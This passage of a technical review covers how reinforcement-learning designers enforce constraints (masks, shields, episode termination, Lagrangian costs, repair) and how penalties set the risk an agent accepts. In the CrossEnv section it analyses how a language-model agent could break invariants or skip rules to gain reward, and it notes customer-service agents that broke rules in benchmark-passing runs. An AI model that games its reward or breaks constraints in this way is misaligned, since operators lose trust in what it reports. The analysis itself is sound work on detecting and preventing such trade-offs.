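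The set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions after which some policy can still satisfy the constraint at every later step. Restricting the agent to these actions guarantees that it satisfies the constraint during and after training, provided it starts in a state with at least one safe action. The designer needs a description of the safe set, which usually requires a model of the system, and the shield must solve an optimisation problem whenever it corrects an action. Markgraf and colleagues also assume the set is convex (it contains every point between any two of its members), so there is always exactly one closest safe action.

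Correcting actions can make learning harder. If a motor may apply at most 10 units of torque, an agent that requests 12 and one that requests 30 both get 10 and earn the same reward. The agent can't tell from its reward which request was closer to safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which at 0.1 per unit would be 0.2 for the first request and 2 for the second. The shield already prevents the violation, so this penalty only has to help the agent learn and can be small.

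A simpler rule may be enough to block one known exploit. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris with two arms. The spacecraft was supposed to fly to the debris, but it could reach out and pull the debris in. To prevent this, they multiplied every arm command by a number that is close to zero at a distance and rises as the spacecraft approaches. This rule makes the exploit impossible rather than only discouraging it, as a penalty would. However, grasping became unreliable only when they removed both this rule and a similar distance-based adjustment to the reward.

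### Ending the episode

With early termination, the program tests the state after each action and ends the episode at the first violation. Violations still happen during training, but at most once per episode. The agent learns to avoid them because it loses the rewards it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

How much the agent loses through early termination depends on when the violation happens. If it earns 1 per step for 100 steps, it loses 90 by violating the constraint after step 10 but only 1 after step 99. In the rewiring task, where all the reward arrives at the end, any early stop would reduce the return to 0. The break-even rule then applies with $P = 0$, so the agent would accept a violation risk of up to 9.1% for a 10% gain. Designers often add a penalty to make termination a stronger deterrent. Termination also rules out every plan that passes through a disconnected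 network, even if the agent would have repaired it.

When rewards are negative, ending the episode early can encourage violations instead of deterring them. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches a target 20 seconds away, and the episode ends if it falls. Walking to the target returns −20, but falling after 2 seconds returns −2. The robot will learn to fall unless the penalty for falling is greater than 18. In general, the penalty has to exceed the largest loss the agent could avoid by ending the episode.

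The designer could instead add a constant to every reward. With 2 added per second, the robot earns 1 per second while it walks, so falling after 2 seconds returns only 2. But if reaching the target also ends the episode, the robot has a reason to walk slowly. To prevent this, the episode should continue to a fixed time limit, with the robot earning 2 per second after it arrives. With a limit of 30 seconds, arriving after 20 seconds returns 40 and arriving after 25 returns 35.

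### Constraints as Terminations

Ending the episode at any violation can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on quantities such as joint torques, speeds and contact forces. An untrained robot probably breaks at least one constantly.

Their method, Constraints as Terminations, removes only part of the future reward. At each step, it calculates a termination probability

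$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. The learner multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$. The simulation continues, so the robot can still learn to recover.

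For example, suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot uses 3.5, the largest recent excess is 2 and $p^{\max}$ is 25%. Then $\delta$ is 6.25%. The robot loses 6.25 if its expected reward from that step onwards is 100, and 62.5 if it is 1,000. The penalty therefore scales with the reward, unlike the fixed −10 in the rewiring study. A violation is still worthwhile if it raises later rewards by more than $\delta/(1-\delta)$, or 6.7% here.

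Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 100% for collisions and excessive foot forces, which they treat as hard constraints, and raised it from 5% to 25% during training for the other constraints. The table shows simulation results on flat ground, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | Task reward | Time with a joint above its torque limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End all reward at any violation | 0 | – |
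| Constraints as Terminations, every constraint hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, which charges for constraint costs | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

They then tested the method on a real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also treated the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. The difference came mainly from climbing stairs sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

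### Penalties that shrink during a violation

Constraints as Terminations has its own problem with negative rewards, which Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a study of a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Robot rewards often include penalties for using too much power or moving jerkily. The method multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$, so a constraint violation shrinks these penalties too.

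Suppose the robot earns 2 for its task and loses 3 for using power, for a total of −1. If it also breaks a torque limit and $\delta$ is 25%, the total becomes −0.75, so the violation improves its reward for that step. If the constraint is hard, $\delta$ is 100% and the power penalty disappears. High torque also tends to mean high power, so the penalty tends to be weakest when the robot is using the most power. Even when the total is positive, so that a violation lowers it, the robot has less reason to save power during the violation.

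The remedy is to make every part of the reward non-negative, so that a violation can only reduce the total. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power $\psi$, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues add a reward proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power rises. In the example, if the power reward is 0.05, the total is 2.05 without a violation and 1.54 with one.

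The exponential curve is almost flat at high power. Reducing power from $10\mu$ to $5\mu$ raises this reward by less than 1% of its maximum, so the robot has little incentive to make this reduction. The lunar study's comparisons removed constraints but kept the positive rewards, so they don't show how much those rewards helped.

The trained robot broke no hard constraint in 5,000 simulated ten-second episodes on easy ground. If the episodes were independent, the true failure rate is probably below 0.06%. The robot did exceed its speed limit, a soft constraint, 11.6% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and the limit was 0.25 metres per second, so the robot could reach them in time without speeding only by moving at the limit for the whole episode. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expect the method to produce some soft violations, since the robot can accept them to do better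 at the task.

The spacecraft study also found a weakness in how the method scales violations. Suppose a position error exceeds its limit by 2 metres during the approach but by only 2 centimetres during the grasp. If the method divides both by the largest recent excess, the grasp error produces only 1% of the maximum termination probability. The researchers therefore split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight limit that applies only during contact, each with its own scale.

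### A running cost

A Lagrangian method, which trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$, adjusts the multiplier after each batch of episodes to keep the average total cost within its limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat C$ is the average total cost in the batch, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the four-machine network, let the cost be 1 for each move that leaves the network disconnected, with $d = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.5$ and no discounting. Suppose the agent always finds the best plan for the current multiplier and chooses the safe plan in a tie. At first $\lambda$ is 0, so the agent deletes A–B and then C–D, for a return of 7 and a cost of 1. The multiplier rises by 0.45 per batch and reaches 3.15 after seven batches. The agent then switches to the safe plan, which returns 4, and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per batch. Once it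 drops below 3, the agent disconnects D again.

From then on, the agent disconnects D in every episode of one batch out of ten. The average over many batches is 0.1, but a designer who stops training during one of those batches gets a policy that always disconnects D. With a limit of zero, the multiplier could never fall, so in this example it would stop at 3, the break-even penalty. If random exploration kept causing violations, the multiplier would keep rising.

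Constrained policy optimisation tries to avoid such swings by limiting how much each update can change the policy, while keeping the estimated average cost within its limit. According to Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues in the spacecraft study, the method guarantees that each update nearly satisfies the constraints, but these constraints still limit only the average cost.

These methods usually need a separate estimate of future cost for each constraint, which is a burden for a robot with 60 constraints. Designers can reduce the number of estimates by grouping similar constraints, as Chane-Sane and colleagues did for N-P3O. The added complexity doesn't always produce safer behaviour. N-P3O exceeded the torque limit far more often than Constraints as Terminations did, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues' learned penalty also beat standard constrained methods on safety.

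If the cost comes only from a final check, the Lagrangian method needs just one check per episode.

### Masks and penalties in routing

The clearest measured comparison between masks and a penalty on the finished result comes from routing. Bi and colleagues compared three solvers on routes with time windows. The first uses a reward based only on route length, plus a local mask that checks only whether the vehicle can reach the next stop in time. The second adds their graded terminal penalty for lateness, and the third adds the one-step look-ahead mask to both. Li and colleagues later tested their backtracking solver on the same kinds of problem. They also reran the look-ahead solver and got results similar to those of Bi and colleagues, so the columns below are broadly comparable.

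| Problem set | Local mask | With penalty | With penalty and look-ahead | Backtracking solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, 50 customers | 100% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Easy, 100 customers | 100% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Medium, 50 customers | 100% | 14.9% | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| Medium, 100 customers | 100% | 18.8% | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| Hard, 50 customers | 100% | 39.3% | 5.5% | 0.00% |
| Hard, 100 customers | 100% | 100% | 31.5% | 0.00% |

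The percentages are shares of invalid routes. The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in invalid routes on easy problems, but on the hardest set the solver trained with it never finds a valid route. Look-ahead greatly reduces the invalid share on that set, and training with the predicted mask instead of the calculated one reduced it further, to 13.2%.

A planner can also try several routes and keep the best valid one. These solvers made eight attempts per problem. On the medium set with 100 customers, 18.8% of the penalty-only solver's individual routes failed, but all eight attempts failed on just 0.1% of problems. On the hard set with 50 customers, all eight failed on 35.3% of problems. Repeated attempts with a final check are much less useful when failures are concentrated on the same problems, as they were on the hard set.

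Li and colleagues prove that every route their backtracking solver produces is valid if a valid route exists and the solver can backtrack without limit. With a limit, the guarantee no longer holds, but the results can still be very good. On the hardest set, the solver took 18 seconds, compared with 28 for the look-ahead solver and 4.3 hours for PyVRP, a conventional solver, and its routes were only 0.2% longer than PyVRP's. Results were slightly worse for ships with load limits at each port, with up to 0.8% of routes invalid.

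The backtracking solver also takes as input how many times it has revised its current choice and whether it has reached its limit. Without this input, a partial route would look the same whether the solver had just reached it or had already tried several ways to continue. In a test with 50 customers, the extra input produced shorter routes and slightly fewer invalid ones.

### When an exact mask hinders learning

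A mask can be correct and easy to compute but still lead to worse solutions. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* gives an example in which a fleet of vehicles makes deliveries and pickups under limits on capacity, route length and arrival times. If one vehicle can't reach a customer, another can go there directly from the depot, so dead ends are much less of a problem than with a single vehicle.

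The strict mask removed more than 60% of the possible stops. With 100 customers, the masked solver's routes were on average 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools, a conventional solver. When the solver was trained with a relaxed mask and a penalty instead, its routes were 1.6% shorter than OR-Tools'. Both versions produced only valid solutions.

A correct mask doesn't remove any valid solution, so the masked solver could in principle have found the same routes. The researchers attribute the difference to learning, saying the mask left the solver too few options to explore. They refer to both relaxing and removing the masks, and they credit masking for the absence of violations in their full solver. The result is therefore better evidence for loosening a mask than for removing it. On a simpler problem with only a capacity limit, removing the mask made the routes slightly longer.

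### Repairing finished solutions

The same paper also tests its two-part solver, which builds a complete route and then repairs it. The table shows the share of hard 50-customer problems for which each method found no valid route.

| Method | Problems with no valid route | Time for 10,000 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 37.3% | 4 seconds |
| Penalty and look-ahead | 2.67% | 7 seconds |
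| Penalty, then 10 repair steps | 0.01% | 27 seconds |
| Penalty and look-ahead, then 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 52 seconds |

With 50 customers, a penalty followed by repair worked better than look-ahead alone, and almost as well as look-ahead followed by repair. Look-ahead made more difference with 100 customers. After 20 repair steps, 2.3% of problems still lacked a valid route when look-ahead wasn't used, compared with 0.02% when it was.

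The route builder and the repair stage had to train together. Adding a short repair stage to an already trained look-ahead solver lowered the failure rate only from 2.67% to 2.59%. In joint training, the route builder also learns to imitate successfully repaired routes, so a failed attempt can produce an example of a good solution instead of just a penalty.

A designer could write the repair procedure for the rewiring task by hand, since $c-1$ rewirings can always reconnect a network in $c$ pieces. The designer could reserve some of the budget for repairs and end the agent's turn before the network split into more pieces than the reserve could reconnect. Rewarding the entropy of the repaired network would give the agent a reason to leave splits that were easy to repair well, without a disconnection penalty.

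### Comparison of methods

The table assumes that each test is correct and that an episode has $T$ steps. A mask may have to test many actions at each step.

| Method | Constraint enforced | Checks per episode | Guarantee during training | Guarantee after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal penalty | Final state | 1 | None | None in general; no violations if the system is deterministic, the penalty is large enough and the policy is optimal |
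| Exact mask | Final state or every step, depending on the test | $T$ | No violations | No violations while the mask is in use |
| One-step look-ahead mask | Final state or every step, approximately | $T$ | None | None |
| Backtracking | The finished plan | $T$, plus one or more per backward step | None with a limited number of backward steps | A valid plan if one exists and backward steps are unlimited |
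| Shield | Every step | $T$ | No violations if the model is accurate | No violations while the shield is in use and the model is accurate |
| Ending the episode | Every step | Up to $T$ | At most one violation per episode | None |
| Constraints as Terminations | Every step, with some violations tolerated | $T$ | None | None |
| Running cost with a Lagrange multiplier | Average total cost | $T$, or 1 if only the final state has a cost | None | Average cost within the limit if training converges |
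| Constrained policy optimisation | Average total cost | $T$ | Average cost close to the limit or below it at each update | Average cost close to the limit or below it |
| Learned repair | The finished plan | 1, plus one per repair step | None | None |
| Rule-based repair in the rewiring task | Final state | 1 per rewiring to protect the reserve, plus repairs | Connected network after repair | Connected network after repair |

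## What a penalty says about the designer's priorities

If the penalty for a disconnected network is 10, an agent will risk disconnecting it for a large enough gain, whereas a hard constraint forbids disconnection whatever the gain. The two still lead to the same behaviour in a deterministic system if a plan without violations exists, the penalty exceeds Massiani and colleagues' threshold, and the agent finds the best plan.

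A penalty and a constraint differ when every plan carries some risk. Suppose links can fail by chance while the agent works, so that even doing nothing might end with a disconnected network. No plan then satisfies a constraint that allows no risk, and the agent has no way to choose. The designer could instead have the agent minimize risk, but it would then choose a plan that returns 4 with a 1.00% risk of failure over one that returns 40 with a 1.01% risk, which few designers would want.

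If the agent never finds the best plan, it has to choose among worse ones, and a penalty may rank those differently than the designer would.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. This is the *reward hypothesis*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over histories. They prove that some reward function and discount reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

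1. *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
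5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The fifth makes it possible to calculate the value $u$ of a history one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the rest of the history, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ can vary between steps.

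A hard constraint violates continuity. In the four-machine network, a designer with a hard constraint prefers the safe plan, which returns 4, to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to disconnecting D. Continuity requires some gamble between the safe plan and disconnecting D to be exactly as good as doing nothing. But a gamble with any chance of disconnecting D is worse than doing nothing, and a gamble with no such chance is just the safe plan, which is better. If $-P$ replaces the reward for disconnecting D, the break-even risk is $4/(4+P)$, which is 29% for a penalty of 10 and 0.4% for a penalty of 1,000, but never zero.

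A limit on average cost can violate independence too. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small constrained decision problem, and the four-machine network gives a similar result with a cost limit of 0.1. The safe plan is better than the unsafe plan of disconnecting D, which has a cost of 1 and so exceeds the limit. Suppose the agent instead follows one of these plans in a tenth of episodes and does nothing in the rest. The mixture with the safe plan has an average return of 0.4 and no cost, while the mixture with the unsafe plan has an average return of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with the unsafe plan is better, which reverses the original ranking.

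The fifth axiom can fail when a designer applies a single penalty if the network was ever disconnected. If the first move disconnects it, a second disconnection no longer matters, but rent savings matter as much as before, so no single factor describes both changes. Adding a flag for past violations to the state, as described earlier, solves this problem but not the failure of continuity.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that their notion is too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can't represent values that have no common scale, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

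The disagreement is about whether anyone has a requirement they would never trade off against other goals. An operator who says that a network must never be disconnected will still refuse to buy unlimited backup cables, which suggests that the operator places a very large but finite weight on avoiding disconnection. The operator may have no idea how large that weight is, but a designer who writes a penalty has to choose a number.

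### Ranking imperfect policies

A reward for one known policy is easy to write. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other. This is little help in practice, because a designer who already knows the right action in every state doesn't need the agent to learn it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the designer does. They argue that the full ranking matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if that ranking is equivalent to ordering policies by a weighted sum of those objectives.

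This rules out a safety-first ranking, which compares policies by safety and uses task reward only to break ties. It also rules out maximising one objective while requiring a minimum level of another, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum.

The four-machine network shows why safety-first fails. The table gives average returns after subtracting a terminal penalty of 10 or 1,000 for each failure.

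| Policy | Chance of disconnecting D | Return, penalty 10 | Return, penalty 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the safe plan | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually follow the safe plan | 0.1% | 3.99 | 3.00 |
| Follow it less reliably | 10% | 3.30 | −95.7 |

A safety-first designer would rank the policies in the order shown. Penalties of 10 and 1,000 both put the safe plan first, but a penalty of 10 puts doing nothing last. A penalty of 1,000 ranks doing nothing above the policy with a 10% risk but still below the one with a 0.1% risk. Ranking it above both would take a penalty of more than 4,003. However large the penalty, some policy with a still smaller risk would outrank doing nothing. A designer who would accept a 0.1% risk to save the rent has no reason to object, so the theorem matters only to someone who really puts safety first.

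Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward, even if the designer cares only about which policies are best. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states.

Suppose an agent picks a cable supplier for one office and then for another, and the designer wants different suppliers so that one company's failure can't cut off both offices. If "X then Y" and "Y then X" are both optimal, X and Y must be equally good choices at each office, so "X then X" is also optimal.

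The argument assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the state leaves out the first choice. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state resolves the example. A final check on the finished network also works, because the network contains both cables. A designer can also use several rewards at once, as in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). This can express more tasks than a single reward, but Bowling and colleagues point out that it requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

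Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or report that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time, though listing the acceptable policies would be impractical for a network of any significant size.

### Keeping safety separate

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, the set of robot tasks mentioned earlier, and tested agents trained to maximise task reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit. This lets the designer decide how many violations are acceptable without deciding how much reward to subtract for each one.

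A requirement stated as a limit doesn't change when the task reward changes. In the rewiring study, the larger rewards under Shannon entropy made the fixed penalty relatively weaker, but a limit of 1% on disconnected networks would have stayed at 1%.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues, by contrast, would rather find a better reward than use a cost function, and they propose the Minmax penalty for this purpose. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that agents trained with one may still violate the constraint unacceptably often because designers typically set a high limit.

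Their result, that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because it concerns only the optimal policy and compares only policies that don't randomise. A finite environment has a finite number of these policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, and a large enough penalty can outweigh any gain from taking even that much extra risk. Skalse and Abate include random mixtures of policies, whose risks can be arbitrarily close together.

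Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest giving milder harms a fraction of the full penalty. Those fractions would also determine how the agent trades one harm against another. If breaking a vase received 1% of the penalty for hitting a baby, the agent would treat breaking a vase for certain as equivalent to a 1% risk of hitting a baby.

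A cost limit seems easier to choose well than a penalty, because it is in units of violations. With a penalty, the designer has to calculate how much risk it allows.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. It examines ten closely and does this calculation for the rewards in the nine that allow it.

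For each reward, they compared the returns $G$ of three trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it crashes halfway. In the third, it stays parked. They then found the probability of success, $p$, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

At that probability, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash. Adding the half trip before the crash and multiplying by the trip length gives the distance per crash.

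For example, suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre, loses 100 for a crash and earns nothing while parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip returns 10, and a crash halfway returns $5 - 100 = -95$. Driving breaks even with parking when the probability of success is $95/105$, or 90.5%. That is 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every $(9.5 + 0.5) \times 10 = 100$ kilometres. The length of the trip cancels out with a reward of this form, so a penalty worth 100 kilometres of progress makes driving better than parking whenever the car averages more than 100 kilometres per crash. A designer who wanted at most one crash every 500,000 kilometres would need a penalty of 500,000.

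Under seven of the nine published rewards, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score higher than a parked one. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation shows how much crash risk each reward allows, not how often the trained cars crashed.

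One defence of small penalties is that a large one may teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

The designers may not have meant to accept these crash rates. In all eight cases where authors described how they designed the reward, they adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way reflects what worked in training and may be weak evidence of how bad the designer thinks a crash is.

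Designers also have few outside standards to follow. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing vehicle-safety standards don't define safety in a way designers can use in a driving reward. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, which at least makes the price of each outcome explicit. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

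The same test applies to the rewiring study, where leaving the network alone is equivalent to staying parked. On BA-2 networks, the average MERW reward was 1.97, so rewiring scores better than doing nothing if it disconnects fewer than $1.97/11.97$, or 16%, of networks. The average Shannon reward was 54.1, which raises the break-even rate to 84%. An agent that disconnects four out of five networks could therefore still score better than one that does nothing, which Doorman and colleagues presumably didn't intend.

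### Trading violations for progress in CrossEnv

Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, train agents on tasks that involve several simulated services, such as reserving a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and the hotel's location. At the end of each attempt, the agent receives the reward

$$R = 0.85\,(P_T - P_0) - 0.20\,(V_T - V_0) - 0.01\,n_{\text{invalid}} + 0.10\,I_F + 0.05\,I_F I_D\, e$$

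- $P$ is the weighted share of task checks that the agent has passed, at the start (0) and the end ($T$).
- $V$ is the weighted share of invariant constraints that are broken. An invariant is a condition that should stay true, for example that unrelated bookings remain unchanged.
- $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid actions.
- $I_F$ is 1 if the agent passes all "execution checks" and gives a valid final answer, and 0 otherwise.
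- $I_D$ is 1 if the agent follows the required procedure for finding tools, and $e$ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for finishing in fewer turns.

Breaking every constraint incurs a penalty of 0.20, which the agent can offset by passing another 23.5% of the task checks. The completion bonuses could increase the loss from violations, but only if the constraints count as execution checks, which Yu and colleagues don't specify. The table therefore shows both cases, assuming that $P$ and $V$ start at zero and leaving out invalid actions and the speed bonus.

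| Attempt | Reward if violations don't affect the bonus | Reward if any violation forfeits the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes every check, breaks nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Passes every check, breaks one of four constraints | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Passes every check, breaks all constraints | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Passes nine of ten checks, breaks nothing | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Passes eight of ten checks, breaks nothing | 0.68 | 0.68 |
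| Passes seven of ten checks, breaks nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose an agent can pass the last of ten checks only by breaking one of four constraints. If violations don't affect the bonus, breaking the constraint raises the agent's reward by about 0.14, and an agent that breaks all four to finish the task scores higher than one that breaks none and passes eight checks. If violations do affect the bonus, the gain is about 0.04, and the agent that breaks all four scores higher than one that breaks none and passes seven.

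An agent that can finish the task without violations has almost no reason to break a constraint. A solution without violations should usually exist, because Yu and colleagues keep only tasks with a reference solution that passes every verification rule. The one reason to break a constraint is the speed bonus, if violations don't forfeit it. On the longer tasks, each turn saved can add 0.005 to the reward, so breaking one of ten constraints, which lowers the reward by 0.02, raises the total if it saves more than four turns.

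But the largest trained agent, with 8 billion parameters, scored only between 11% and 24% on four outside benchmarks. If it struggles as much on its training tasks, it learns mostly from comparisons between flawed attempts, where the size of the penalty for a violation matters. Skalse and Abate were concerned about this situation.

The training algorithm also changes how much the penalty affects the agent. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the attempts are identical except that one breaks a constraint, that attempt ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below average, however small the penalty. If half the attempts complete the task and the others pass only half the checks, a penalty of 0.02 shifts an attempt by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This scaling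 never changes which attempt scores higher, so if breaking a constraint gains more reward than the penalty removes, the agent still scores higher by breaking it.

Claw-Eval, one of the four benchmarks, instead multiplies the rest of the score by a safety score, so an attempt with a safety score of zero scores zero overall, even if it completes the task. This is stricter than subtracting 0.20, but an agent that maximises its average score would still accept some risk of scoring zero for a large enough gain.

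Yu and colleagues report success rates and shares of checks passed, but no separate violation rate, so their results don't show whether the agents learned to accept violations in exchange for progress. That rate would be worth measuring, because the customer-service agents described earlier often broke rules in runs that passed their benchmark.

### Reporting the violation rate

An agent can earn a good average return and still violate the constraint in some episodes, so the designer should report the share of episodes that fail the final check and the average task reward for those that pass. Even if an agent has no failures in $n$ independent test episodes, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Passing on all of 100 networks therefore rules out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If training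 takes place on real equipment, the designer should count violations during training separately.

Readers need to know the penalty, the reward scale, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode to work out how much risk is worth taking under the reward function. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, and only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

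It also helps to state the highest acceptable violation rate before training. Otherwise, a designer who sees a 2% rate alongside a large gain in entropy may decide that 2% was acceptable all along.
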